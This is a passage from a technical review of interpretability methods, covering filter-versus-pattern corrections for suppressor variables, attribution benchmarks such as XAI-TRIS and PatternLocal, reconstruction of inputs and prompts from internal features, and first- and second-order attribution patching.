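A = Σₓ W Σₛ⁻¹.

For a single filter w, this is the covariance of each input with the model's output, divided by the variance of the output. It equals the covariance-weighted inverse from the theory section when the output has no noise. The formula applies to any linear detector, including one for a concept in a network's internal features.

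Brain researchers still use this method. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity, because the raw weights are also nonzero for areas whose signals only help cancel correlated noise. The paper reports only the sizes of the patterns, since their signs can depend on arbitrary choices such as which class to label as positive.

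### A model that is already an inverse

The forward operator in this example is the matrix M = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], which generates the data (x₁, x₂) from (s, d), much as L turns rock properties into echoes. The trained model is the top row of the inverse, M⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [0, 1]], so training has already produced part of an inverse. The model's gradient is that row written as a column, which is the first column of (M⁻¹)ᵀ, whereas a migration image comes from the transpose of the forward operator, Lᵀ.

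The pattern (1, 0) is the first column of M. If we had the filters for both s and d, we could make them the columns of W and recover all of M as (Wᵀ)⁻¹. *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models* computes patterns this way for EEG recordings. With only the filter for s, W is missing a column, so computing the pattern also requires the covariance of the data.

The filter and pattern are equal when M is orthonormal and there is no further noise, because then M⁻¹ = Mᵀ and so (M⁻¹)ᵀ = M. More generally, they point in the same direction only when multiplying w by Σₓ just rescales it. This happens if the noise is equally strong in every direction and the model is the best linear one. A distractor at an angle to the signal usually makes the filter and pattern point in different directions.

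### Tests on linear data

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out what popular methods return for a noisier version of the two-input problem. The label is +1 or −1 and appears only in x₁. Both inputs contain Gaussian noise, with standard deviations τ₁ and τ₂ and correlation c. The best classifier is linear, with weight ratio w₂/w₁ = −cτ₁/τ₂. With c = 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the ratio is −1.01, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than the informative input's.

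| Method | What it measures | Credit to the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The model's weights | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | The average gradient times the distance from a baseline | Yes |
| LIME | The weights of a linear model fitted near one input | Yes |
| SHAP | The average effect of learning an input's value | Yes |
| Permutation importance | The rise in error when one input is shuffled | Yes |
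| Pixel flipping | The rise in error when one input is removed | Yes |
| Pattern | The covariance of each input with the output | No |
| FIRM | How much the expected output varies with one input | No |

Pixel flipping is also often used to evaluate other methods. If removing a suppressor makes predictions worse, a map that highlights the suppressor scores well, so such tests cannot show whether an input is associated with the target.

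Wilming, Budding and colleagues tested more methods on images of 8 by 8 pixels. The signal occupied two blobs, in the upper left and lower left corners. The distractor occupied the two upper corners, so it overlapped the signal in the upper left, and correlated noise covered the whole image. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them.

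They scored each map by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel ranks above a randomly chosen pixel without signal. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect map scores 1. At the highest signal strength, where the classifiers were almost always right, the pattern and FIRM came close to 1. LIME and permutation importance levelled off near 0.6. Permutation importance and LRP gave much less credit to the lower left corner, which held only signal, than to the upper right corner, which held only distractor.

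These results are strong evidence that many maps fail to show association, but weaker evidence that patterns explain a model's decisions. The correct answer in this benchmark is the set of pixels that covary with the label. A pattern measures covariance with the model's output, which nearly equals the label when the classifier is accurate, so it should do well almost by definition. PatternNet, which extends the pattern to networks, also scored close to 1, but Wilming and colleagues noticed that its maps for individual images barely resembled those images and closely matched its average map for the whole dataset.

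### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

Kindermans and colleagues designed PatternNet to extend Haufe's correction to deep networks. For each unit with weights w and output y = wᵀx before the ReLU, they compute a pattern a = Cov(x, y)/Var(y) from training data. PatternNet runs ordinary backpropagation with the patterns in place of the weights to show the signal. PatternAttribution instead uses the product of each weight and its pattern entry to show contributions.

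ReLUs require a change, because a unit that is off passes nothing on. Its weights only need to cancel the distractors that are present when it is on. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate a separate pattern for those inputs,

a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]) / (wᵀE₊[xy] − wᵀE₊[x]E[y]),

where E₊ is the average over inputs that turn the unit on.

Kindermans and colleagues tested the idea on VGG-16, the photograph classifier from the previous section. For every unit, they subtracted the estimated signal from the input and measured how well a linear model could predict the unit's output from what remained. A good estimate should leave little information about the output. In the first layer, the gradient direction removed some of this information. In higher layers, it did little better than a random direction, while the learned patterns removed much more. The result counts against reading a unit's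 weights as a picture of what it detects. It is weaker evidence for the patterns, because the researchers derived them from the same criterion, although they used new images for the test.

A second test replaced patches of each photograph with their average colour, starting with the patches that a method scored highest. The prediction fell fastest for PatternAttribution with the separate ReLU patterns. With the simple linear pattern, the prediction fell more slowly than with a method based on the weights, and only a random order was slower. So multiplying by a covariance at every unit does not always improve an attribution map for a nonlinear network.

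### XAI-TRIS

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) made the tests harder by using tasks that a linear model cannot solve. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and contains one or both of two Tetris shapes, a T and an L, on a noisy background.

| Task | What determines the class |
|---|---|
| LIN | A T in one fixed place or an L in another, added to the background |
| MULT | The same, but the shape multiplies the background |
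| RIGID | A T or an L at a random position and rotation |
| XOR | Both shapes in fixed places, with equal or opposite brightness signs |

The background was independent noise, smoothed noise, or a photograph. Smoothing creates suppressors because pixels beside a shape then share noise with the pixels under it, and a network can use the neighboring pixels to cancel that noise. Clark and colleagues compared 16 attribution methods on three kinds of model. They measured how far a map's credit would have to move to match the true shape, and how much of the credit lay inside that shape.

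Smoothing the noise usually made the attribution maps worse. With smoothed noise, a simple edge detector that did not use the network beat nearly every attribution method on RIGID and XOR. Networks with similar accuracy could also produce very different maps. The RIGID results need some caution because the researchers had to make the shapes very bright before all the networks could solve the task.

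PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on LIN but worse on most of the nonlinear tasks, especially RIGID, where the shapes move. Yet they did best on XOR, which Clark and colleagues explain by noting that the two methods tend to show the complete pattern of both shapes, and every XOR image contains both. A method that mostly reproduces what is typical of the training data would succeed and fail on these same tasks.

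XOR also exposes a difficulty with defining importance as association. In one class, both shapes are bright or both are dark, while in the other class one is bright and the other dark. Each pixel of the T and the L is therefore bright half the time in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the class, even though the two shapes together determine it. Clark and colleagues reasonably count these pixels as important because of how they built the data, but a test of each pixel against the label would not identify them.

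### PatternLocal

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, try to correct the explanation of one input at a time. Their method, PatternLocal, starts with a linear approximation of the network near that input, which can come from the gradient or from LIME. Let w be its weights and ỹ = wᵀx its output. The method then takes real training inputs, gives more influence to those near the input in question, and computes

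a = Cov(x, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ),

where λ is regularization. It uses ỹ instead of the true label so that the result still depends on the model.

One small example has three inputs, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the class depends on the sign of s₁s₂. The function (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) equals s₁s₂. At s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, its gradient is (1, 2, 1), so the suppressor x₃ appears as important as x₁. Multiplying the gradient by the covariance of the data gives (1, 2, 0).

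This calculation uses the covariance of all the data, while PatternLocal uses only the covariance near one input. If the neighbourhood is small, the correlations that reveal the suppressor disappear. For Gaussian data with covariance C and Gaussian weighting of width h, the local covariance is (C⁻¹ + I/h²)⁻¹. For the two-input model x₁ − x₂, the result is proportional to (1 + 1/h², −1/h²).

| Width of the neighbourhood, h | Result, up to scale | Suppressor's score relative to x₁'s |
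|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.01, −0.01) | 1% |
| 1 | (2, −1) | 50% |
| 0.1 | (101, −100) | 99% |

A wide neighbourhood gives the pattern, but the linear approximation of a highly nonlinear network may hold only in a narrow neighbourhood, which gives the gradient instead.

PatternLocal also needs a lot of representative training data, with enough examples near each input. For images, it usually has to group pixels into larger patches, and the same patch should mean roughly the same thing in every image. Gjølbye and colleagues note that medical scans, which use standard views, meet this requirement better than ordinary photographs do.

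On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on XOR and on RIGID with independent noise. On RIGID with smoothed noise, it beat the other attribution methods but only matched or fell behind the edge detectors. As smoothed noise gradually replaced independent noise in the XOR task, PatternLocal's scores stayed stable, as expected of a method that removes suppressors, while the other methods' scores got worse.

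In a second test, a network had to classify artificial lesions in brain scans as compact or irregular. The table gives the distance error and the share of credit outside the lesions, first for whole maps and then for only the parts that scored above 0.9. Lower values are better for both measures.

| Method | Distance, whole map | Outside, whole map | Distance, top parts | Outside, top parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
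| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Plain gradient | 0.124 | 93% | 0.171 | 80% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |

PatternLocal improved on LIME, which it builds on, but on whole maps it did worse than every gradient-based method in the comparison. Gjølbye and colleagues consider it more realistic to evaluate only the top parts of the maps, since users often look only at the strongest regions. On those parts, PatternLocal had the lowest distance error but put more of its credit outside the lesions than the gradient methods did on average. The gradient methods' results varied greatly between scans, however. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks.

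The comparison also favoured PatternLocal because the researchers tuned its settings against the true shapes or lesions in a validation set, which nobody would know in a real problem. They tuned LIME and integrated gradients the same way, but the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and one other method had no settings to tune.

### The case for explaining the model

The model x₁ − x₂ uses x₂, so its gradient still correctly describes the model's sensitivity. An engineer who wants to know what happens when the sensor for x₂ fails needs the gradient (1, −1), and the pattern (1, 0) would be dangerously wrong. The benchmarks above do not test claims about sensitivity, so they cannot disprove them.

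A pattern may also describe the data more than the model. Suppose a third input, x₃, always equals x₁. The models x₁ − x₂ and x₃ − x₂ then give the same output for every example in the data. Both have the pattern (1, 0, 1), since a pattern depends on the model only through its outputs. But tampering with x₁ would change only the first model's output, so an auditor who had just the patterns could not tell which input to protect.

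*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) examines the same choice for Shapley values, the contribution scores behind SHAP. A Shapley value is the average change in the expected output when we learn an input's value, taken over every order in which we could learn the inputs. The observational version uses what the known inputs imply about the unknown ones, while the interventional version ignores it. In a linear model of mortality that did not include body mass index, the observational version still gave body mass index credit because it correlates with waist size and other inputs that the model used.

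Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and observational scores depends on the purpose. They first trained a model to predict loan defaults and replaced each applicant's highest-scoring features with average values. The predicted risk fell much further when interventional scores were used to choose the features. They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Observational scores from a sparse linear model identified more of the 40 than interventional scores did, because they spread credit across correlated genes when the model had picked only one. They recommend fidelity to the model for most uses, "where the goal is to explain the model itself".

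Shapley values only partly match patterns. Chen and colleagues discuss correlated inputs, not suppressors, and observational Shapley values still give a suppressor a nonzero score. For the model x₁ − x₂ with s = 1 and d = 2, the inputs are (3, 2) and the output is 1. If s and d are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the scores are as follows.

| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
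| Interventional Shapley value | 3 | −2 |
| Observational Shapley value | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Pattern times the output | 1 | 0 |

The scores in each row add up to the output. The first row shows what goes into the subtraction, and the last row shows where the signal is. The observational scores lie between them because learning x₂ after x₁ corrects our estimate of s, even though learning x₂ alone would not.

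### The reply, and what remains in dispute

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues reply that describing the model's function is not enough for most of the purposes people intend. They require, at minimum, the statistical association property, which holds if any input that a method gives significant credit is associated with the target. They argue that people who use attributions to check a model, make scientific discoveries or choose interventions assume this property, whether or not they say so.

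The best example concerns hiring. A model may give the same weight to a protected attribute such as sex whether it exploits the attribute or removes the attribute's influence from another input. In the two-input example, let x₂ be the protected attribute. The output x₁ − x₂ equals s, which is independent of x₂. An auditor who correctly took the weight of −1 to mean that the output is sensitive to x₂, and therefore removed x₂, would make the model less fair. The output would become x₁ = s + d, whose correlation with the protected attribute is about 0.71.

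The reply also applies to the loan test, in which Chen and colleagues measured success by the model's prediction. Changing a suppressor could lower an applicant's predicted risk without making repayment more likely. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) makes a related objection, that focusing on fidelity to the model separates the model from the setting where it affects people. But an applicant who only wants the bank to approve the loan needs to know what would change the prediction.

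Much of the disagreement disappears once each side states its claim. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know which ones the model uses, and that no single explanation can serve every purpose. The two sides still disagree about what people usually take "important" to mean. Tests on synthetic images cannot settle this because it is a question about users.

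The association property also needs refining. Taken literally, it would rule out credit for any pixel in the XOR task, and for x₁ and x₂ in PatternLocal's own three-input example, because each is independent of the class by itself. A version that considered inputs jointly would allow credit for these inputs, but it would also again allow credit for suppressors, since x₂ helps to predict s once x₁ is known. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear how much credit a suppressor should get if it contains a little of the signal.

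Independent evidence would also help, because the same group has largely chosen both the definition of a correct answer and the data that test it. Stefan Haufe co-authored the 2014 formula, both papers led by Wilming, XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal and the call for formalization. The mathematics is easy to check, and the group has published code for the benchmarks. But the researchers put the suppressors into the data deliberately, so the benchmark scores do not show how often, or how heavily, real networks rely on suppressors.

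## Experiments that reconstruct inputs from internal features

Reconstructing an input from a feature is a direct way to find out what information the feature contains. If a program can recover an apple's colour from a layer's activations, those activations must carry information about colour, unless the program got it elsewhere. This exception matters because many photographs can produce nearly the same activations, so every reconstruction method has to add information that the feature lacks to produce a single picture.

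| Approach | How it produces a picture | What it adds to the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Preimage search | Adjusts an image until its feature matches | A starting image and a preference for natural-looking images |
| Trained decoder | Runs a second network from features to images | Training images |
| Repaired backpropagation | Corrects the VJP at several points on its way back | Calibration images, and the Jacobians of the image that produced the feature |

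### Searching for a matching image

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, start from random noise and minimize

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λR(x),

where Φ(x) is the feature that image x produces and Φ₀ is the target feature. R(x) is an image prior, which penalizes extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. In a longer follow-up, *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015), they call the result a natural pre-image.

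The gradient of the mismatch is 2Jᵀ(Φ(x) − Φ₀), so each step of the search applies an adjoint. The search as a whole is still an inversion because it recomputes J and applies Jᵀ to the remaining mismatch at each step, as full-waveform inversion does.

The starting image can affect the reconstruction. Suppose a feature adds two pixels and the target is 1. Without a prior, every step changes both pixels equally, because Jᵀ = (1, 1). A search that starts at (0.2, 0.4) ends at (0.4, 0.6), and one that starts at (0.5, 0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3). Both results match the target exactly, and each keeps the difference between the pixels that was in its starting noise.

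Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed 100 photographs from their features at every layer of a classifier closely modelled on AlexNet. The average mismatch between the features of a reconstruction and those of its original rarely exceeded 20% of the typical distance between two photographs' features. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers stayed faithful to the photograph but became fuzzier in deeper layers. Reconstructions from the last layers contained similar parts in different arrangements, such as several copies of a flamingo at different positions and sizes.

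For the final layer, the mismatch was 8.5% with a strong smoothness penalty and 5.3% with a weak one, but the images with the weak penalty barely resembled photographs. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose the penalty partly by eye, so a recognizable picture from a late layer reflects both the feature and the prior imposed by the penalty. The search still uses less outside information than a deconvolution network, which also needs the switches from intermediate layers.

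### Training a decoder

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network, a decoder, to predict photographs from their features by minimizing the squared error in the pixels. The best decoder returns the average of all the photographs that could have produced the features, so blur in its output shows which details the features leave undetermined. For example, if the two-pixel images (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common and give the same features, the decoder returns (0.5, 0.5), which may never occur in the data.

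The decoder also learns what photographs usually look like. Dosovitskiy and Brox computed HOG, a hand-designed summary of edge directions, from greyscale versions of photographs and trained a decoder to produce the colour originals. It often coloured sky, grass and trees correctly, although the features contained no colour information. Decoders for AlexNet's later layers produced somewhat realistic images from random features. A plausible detail in a decoded picture may therefore come from the training images.

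HOG also provides a useful comparison of error measures. Both papers tested HOGgles, an earlier inversion method.

| Method | Error in the feature | Error in the image |
|---|---|---|
| HOGgles | 66% | 61% |
| Preimage search | 28% | 63% |
| Trained decoder | Not reported | 24% |

Preimage search matched the feature far better than HOGgles did, but produced images that were no closer to the originals. The decoder's low image error is expected, because Dosovitskiy and Brox trained it to minimize that error.

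For AlexNet, the decoder recovered colours and the rough positions of objects even from the 1,000 class scores. Preimage search gave sharper pictures but lost both. The features contained this information, but nothing in the search favoured the right colours over others that matched the features about equally well.

When Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a photographed apple, they could still recover the colour from the network's class scores. Setting the five largest scores to zero made little difference, so most of the information was in the small scores for other classes. A saliency map for "apple" starts from only the apple score.

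They also replaced every nonzero activation in AlexNet's first fully connected layer with the same positive number. The reconstruction hardly changed, so the decoder got nearly all its information from which units were on. This matters for repaired backpropagation because the Jacobian of a ReLU network depends on the input only through which units are on and which values pooling selects.

### Repairing the backpropagated signal

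Shu's method starts from the VJP and corrects it at several boundaries between blocks of the network. It needs two matrices at each boundary, G and D, which Shu calculates from sample images. For each sample, the program knows the activation h at the boundary and the activation z at the next boundary towards the output. The calibration has four steps:

1. Apply a VJP to z, divided by its number of channels, to get a backpropagated signal r.
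2. Fit G by regularized least squares, so that Gr is as close as possible to h across the samples.
3. Use a JVP to carry the estimate Gr forward, and subtract the result from z. This gives the mismatch z − JGr.
4. Apply a VJP to the mismatch, and fit D to predict the remaining error, h − Gr, from the result.

To make a picture, the program starts from the chosen feature and repeats these operations back to the pixels, keeping G and D fixed. At each step, the corrected estimate Gr + DJᵀ(z − JGr) replaces z at the next boundary back. The program does not copy the true intermediate activations, but it always computes J from the image that produced the feature.

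A network with one input shows why G is not enough. Suppose z = 2h for half the samples and z = 3h for the rest, with h equally variable in both groups. The VJP gives 4h or 9h, and the best single multiplier, G = 13/97 or about 0.134, turns these into estimates of 0.54h and 1.21h. The JVP check shows that the first is too small and the second too large. Because the correction uses each sample's own slope, it can raise one estimate and lower the other, and the best D, about 0.181, changes both to 0.87h.

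Computing the mismatch and sending it back has the same algebraic form as one cycle of least-squares migration, with the fitted matrix D in place of a step size, though Shu derives D as a statistical regression.

G stands in for the covariances that the natural adjoint would need. For images, it has a separate matrix for each spatial frequency, and each matrix can mix all the channels. Results on ResNet18, a convolutional image classifier, were much worse with one matrix for all frequencies or with no mixing between channels.

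### How closely the repaired pictures match

Shu calibrated the method on 4,096 photographs and tested it on 1,024 others. The main measure was cosine similarity to the source image, which is about 0 for unrelated images. For ResNet18, the raw VJP scored 0.0002 and the repaired image scored 0.938. A single linear map from the last layer's VJP to the image scored only 0.072, so repairing the signal in stages was essential.

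| Network | G alone | G and D |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.901 | 0.938 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.734 | 0.845 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.312 | 0.702 |
| Swin-T | 0.178 | 0.504 |

The last two networks are transformers, whose attention layers make the Jacobian vary more from one image to another. This may explain why D helped them most, though Shu did not isolate the cause. Reconstructions from ViT-B/32 matched broad light and dark areas well (similarity 0.789) but fine detail poorly (0.248). Error that accumulates across stages explains much of the shortfall. When Shu supplied the true activation from the next boundary at every stage, the similarity for ViT-B/32 rose from 0.701 to 0.941 on 512 images.

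Shu also compared the method with preimage search on 16 images using ResNet18. After 2,000 steps, the search matched the target feature with a similarity of 0.958, but its images had a similarity of only 0.035 to the source images. Images from searches that started with different noise had a similarity of only 0.101 to each other. The repaired images had a similarity of 0.939 to the source images. Each took 0.139 seconds after calibration, compared with 24 seconds for the search.

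The repaired pictures do worse at reproducing the feature. In a separate test on 512 images, Shu fed them back into the networks, and the resulting features had a similarity to the targets of 0.652 for ResNet18 and 0.248 for ViT-B/32. Shu accepts that search and repair use different information, so the comparison does not show which one inverts the feature better. Shu did not include a trained decoder, which would have been a fairer method to compare with because it also learns from sample images but does not receive the source image's Jacobians.

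Calibration can require a lot of data and memory. For ViT-B/32, similarity was 0.129 with 512 calibration images, 0.648 with 2,048 and 0.724 with 8,192. The fitted matrices take up 0.83 gibibytes for ResNet18 and 25 gibibytes for the larger ResNet50. They also have to be refitted whenever the weights change. With matrices fitted to a different set of trained ResNet18 weights, similarity fell to about zero.

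### The feature or the operating point

The source image's Jacobians describe the network's operating point, the state around which the method treats the network as linear. To separate their effect from the feature's, Shu combined image A's feature with image B's Jacobians. On ResNet18, the resulting picture had a similarity of 0.939 to B and 0.034 to A. Combining B's feature with A's Jacobians gave similarities of 0.939 to A and 0.032 to B.

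The reconstructed picture mostly reflects the operating point, which is the source image at which the Jacobians were computed. In one test, Shu kept the Jacobians but replaced the feature with that of another image, and the average similarity to the source image changed only from 0.9380 to 0.9379. The high similarity is therefore not evidence that ResNet18's feature contains the source image.

An exact inverse could behave the same way. Suppose a layer returns the absolute value of each pixel, with mid-grey as 0. The resulting feature keeps each pixel's size but not its sign. The Jacobian is diagonal, with 1 for each bright pixel and −1 for each dark one, so its adjoint is its inverse.

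| | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| Image A | (2, 1, 1, 2) |
| Image B | (1, 2, −2, −1) |
| Feature of A | (2, 1, 1, 2) |
| Feature of A with the Jacobian of B | (2, 1, −1, −2) |

The combined picture has a similarity of 0.8 to B and 0 to A. With A's own Jacobian, the method would recover A perfectly, but the signs would come from the Jacobian, so the recovery would not prove that the feature contains A.

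A real classifier's Jacobians can contain much more information about the input. Dosovitskiy and Brox found that nearly all the information their decoder used was in the on/off pattern of one late layer, and Shu's method uses derivatives that depend on such patterns throughout the network. Guided backpropagation also uses these patterns to recover images in networks with random weights.

Results for single channels support the same conclusion. In ResNet50, one channel of the last layer that Shu inverted holds only 49 numbers. Yet pictures reconstructed from four such channels, one channel at a time, had similarities of 0.60 to 0.92 to the full source image, which contains 150,528 numbers. The rest of the detail must have come from the Jacobians and the calibrated matrices.

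Shu instead takes the swap as confirmation that the definition of the inverse should include the operating point. On this view, a feature alone does not identify the computation that produced it. The Jacobians select that computation, and the feature "modulates" what comes back through it. Shu explicitly does not treat similarity to the source image as the test of a correct inverse.

Shu also argues that the method does not simply copy the source. A feature of all zeros gives a blank picture, and different channels of the same image give different pictures, with an average similarity of 0.497 on ResNet18. The blank picture is weak evidence, because any linear method without a constant term would produce one. The differences between channels are better evidence that the choice of feature matters, but they could come from the feature's values or from each channel's route through the network.

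Shu's definition is coherent, but under it a picture estimates the input from the feature and the operating point together, so the picture alone can't show what the feature contains. To show that, a researcher would have to keep the Jacobians fixed, change the feature, and find that the picture changed as expected. ResNet18 largely fails this test when the feature comes from another image. With ViT-B/32, the picture depends more on the feature. Its similarity is 0.249 to the image that supplied the feature and 0.100 to the image that supplied the Jacobians, but neither is a close match.

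### The GPT-2 test

Shu also applied the method to GPT-2 small, an early language model. The feature was the output of the sixth attention layer at the last of 16 tokens. The method estimated a vector for each input token, and Shu measured each vector's share of their total squared length.

The first test used 72 contexts ending in an ambiguous word, such as "bank", with earlier words as clues to its meaning.

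| Share of squared length | Raw VJP | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| On the ambiguous word | 0.511 | 0.169 |
| On the clue words | 0.259 | 0.350 |
| Clue words minus randomly chosen words | 0.178 | 0.190 |

The repair moved weight from the ambiguous word to the rest of the context, but it hardly changed the advantage of clue words over random words. The difference of 0.012 was well within the uncertainty. Shu had also picked the sixth layer because that advantage was largest there.

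A second test used sentences in which a nearby noun differed in number from the subject. The raw VJP gave slightly more weight to this noun than to the verb that had to agree with the subject. Repair reversed this order, but G alone did better than G and D together.

When Shu started from tokens earlier in the text, the repaired signal put 43% of its weight on later tokens. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so those tokens cannot have affected the feature. The raw VJP, which is the adjoint, correctly gave them zero weight, so the repair made the sensitivity result worse. Shu therefore restricts the main language claims to the last token.

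In a separate reconstruction test, Shu started from a different output of the sixth layer at every position and replaced each estimated vector with the nearest token embedding in GPT-2's vocabulary. This recovered 44.5% of the tokens exactly, compared with 2.3% from the raw VJP.

### Exact recovery of prompts

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, recover the whole prompt exactly. They first prove that different prompts almost always produce different internal states at the last token, a property called injectivity. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their states is a real-analytic function of the weights, a type of smooth function that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Some weights give the two prompts different states, so random starting weights do too with probability one, and this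 remains true after a finite number of ordinary training steps.

The theorem applies only to models with smooth components and weights that weren't deliberately chosen to make it fail. It would fail, for example, if two words had identical input vectors, because swapping them would not change the model's state. Nikolaou and colleagues ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same state. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also found no matches in Llama 3 and Qwen models, even with activations rounded to 8 bits, though rounding to 4 bits produced some matches.

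Their recovery algorithm, SIPIT, requires the states at every position in one layer. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so SIPIT can recover the tokens in order. It runs possible first tokens through the model until one produces the matching state, then does the same for the second token, and so on. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a 20-token prompt needs at most a million trials, although there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts. Gradients can help choose which tokens to try first, but a forward calculation confirms each match. Recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

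This result depends on restricting the possible inputs. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are whole numbers and f = x₁ + √2·x₂. Because √2 is irrational, no two pairs give the same output, and a search can identify (3, 2) from 3 + 2√2, or about 5.83. The gradient is (1, √2) for every input, and multiplying it by the output gives about (5.83, 8.24). The pseudoinverse gives about (1.94, 2.75), which reproduces the output but is not the original input. If x₁ and x₂ could be any real numbers, infinitely many pairs would give the same output. If we rounded the output to a whole number, (7, 0) and (0, 5) would both give 7.

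The result in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* is compatible with a Jacobian that has a large null space. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) states that transformers are invertible only when their inputs are restricted to language. It also calls a model "invertible" only if someone can find its inverse in practice.

Exact recovery also reveals little about what a particular feature represents. If the whole prompt can be recovered from the last token's state, so can every misspelling and stray comma in it, whether or not the model uses them to choose the next word.

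## Interventions that check what gradients predict

A researcher can test whether a model uses the information in its internal state by changing something inside the network and measuring the effect on the output. Gradients predict these effects, so the experiments directly test claims about sensitivity. The adjoint is the right operation for this prediction because it doesn't require inverting the network's computation.

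### Activation patching and its linear forecast

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one respect. A model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and a second version swaps the names. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces the output of one component with its value from the other prompt, and lets the later layers recalculate. The component might be an attention head, which moves information between tokens. If a is the component's value, a + δ the replacement, and M the score for "Mary", the effect is

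Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

Every component needs its own run, which takes too long for models with thousands of neurons in each layer. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, replaces the runs with a linear forecast, the gradient times the change:

Δ̂ = ∇M · δ.

Two forward passes give the activation changes for all components, and one backward pass gives the gradients. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, by Syed, Rager and Conmy, applies the gradient-based prediction to the connections between components and reports that it identified the connections used in specific tasks better than existing automated methods did.

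The forecast relies on the identity that defines the adjoint. If J maps a change δ at the component to a change in the outputs, and u selects the score M from the outputs, then ∇M = Jᵀu. The forecast ∇M · δ therefore equals ⟨u, Jδ⟩, the resulting change in the score. In a linear network the forecast would be exact, however uneven the singular values of J.

Real networks are not linear, and the gradient's forecast fails badly where an output has saturated, or levelled off. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, the output f(x) = 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.993 at x = 1, where its slope is only 0.034. Patching x from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 0.993, but the gradient predicts a drop of 0.034.

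Attention saturates in the same way. A head's attention weights over tokens add up to 1, and *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small weight α becomes large only after its underlying score rises by about log(1/α). For a weight of 0.001, that is a rise of about 7, which takes the weight to 0.52, whereas the gradient predicts 0.008. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two classes of failure that make attribution patching miss important components.

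### The second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series:

Δ ≈ ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the component's value. It differs from LᵀL, which geophysicists call the Hessian, since H is zero for a linear network and LᵀL is not. The program computes Hδ without building H by differentiating ∇M · δ, which takes one extra backward pass for each component. For large changes, a multi-step version divides δ into equal parts and recalculates both derivatives at the start of each part.

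The saturated function shows what this can and cannot do.

| Change in x | True effect | Gradient | One second-order step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 0 | −0.993 | −0.034 | −0.118 | −0.867 |
| From 0 to 1 | 0.993 | 5 | −7.5 | 0.786 |

One step helps a little in one direction, but in the other it overshoots by far and gets the sign wrong. Zhang and Wang flag such cases with a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the gradient forecast. If the score is near 1 or above, curvature could change the answer completely. The score is 2.5 in both rows of the table.

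The curvature of a component's own activation function cannot replace the curvature of the whole network, because most of the curvature comes from what later layers do with the change. Across three model families, the whole-network curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Correcting with the local value gave errors above 750%.

Zhang and Wang tested 14 combinations of model and task, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were the name task above, completing a year ("The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" needs a number above 32), and recalling facts. They swapped one name for another in the name task and replaced one token with a random one in the other tasks. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

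| Model and task | Gradient | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2, years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too slow |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |

One step reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations. The exception was Pythia-410M on names, where the changes were too large for a single step. The multi-step results are mostly excellent for names, but the error stays high for facts. The multi-step correction and integrated gradients should both approach the exact effect as the steps get finer. It is therefore puzzling that on Gemma-2-2B they agree closely with each other but are both still about 40% off.

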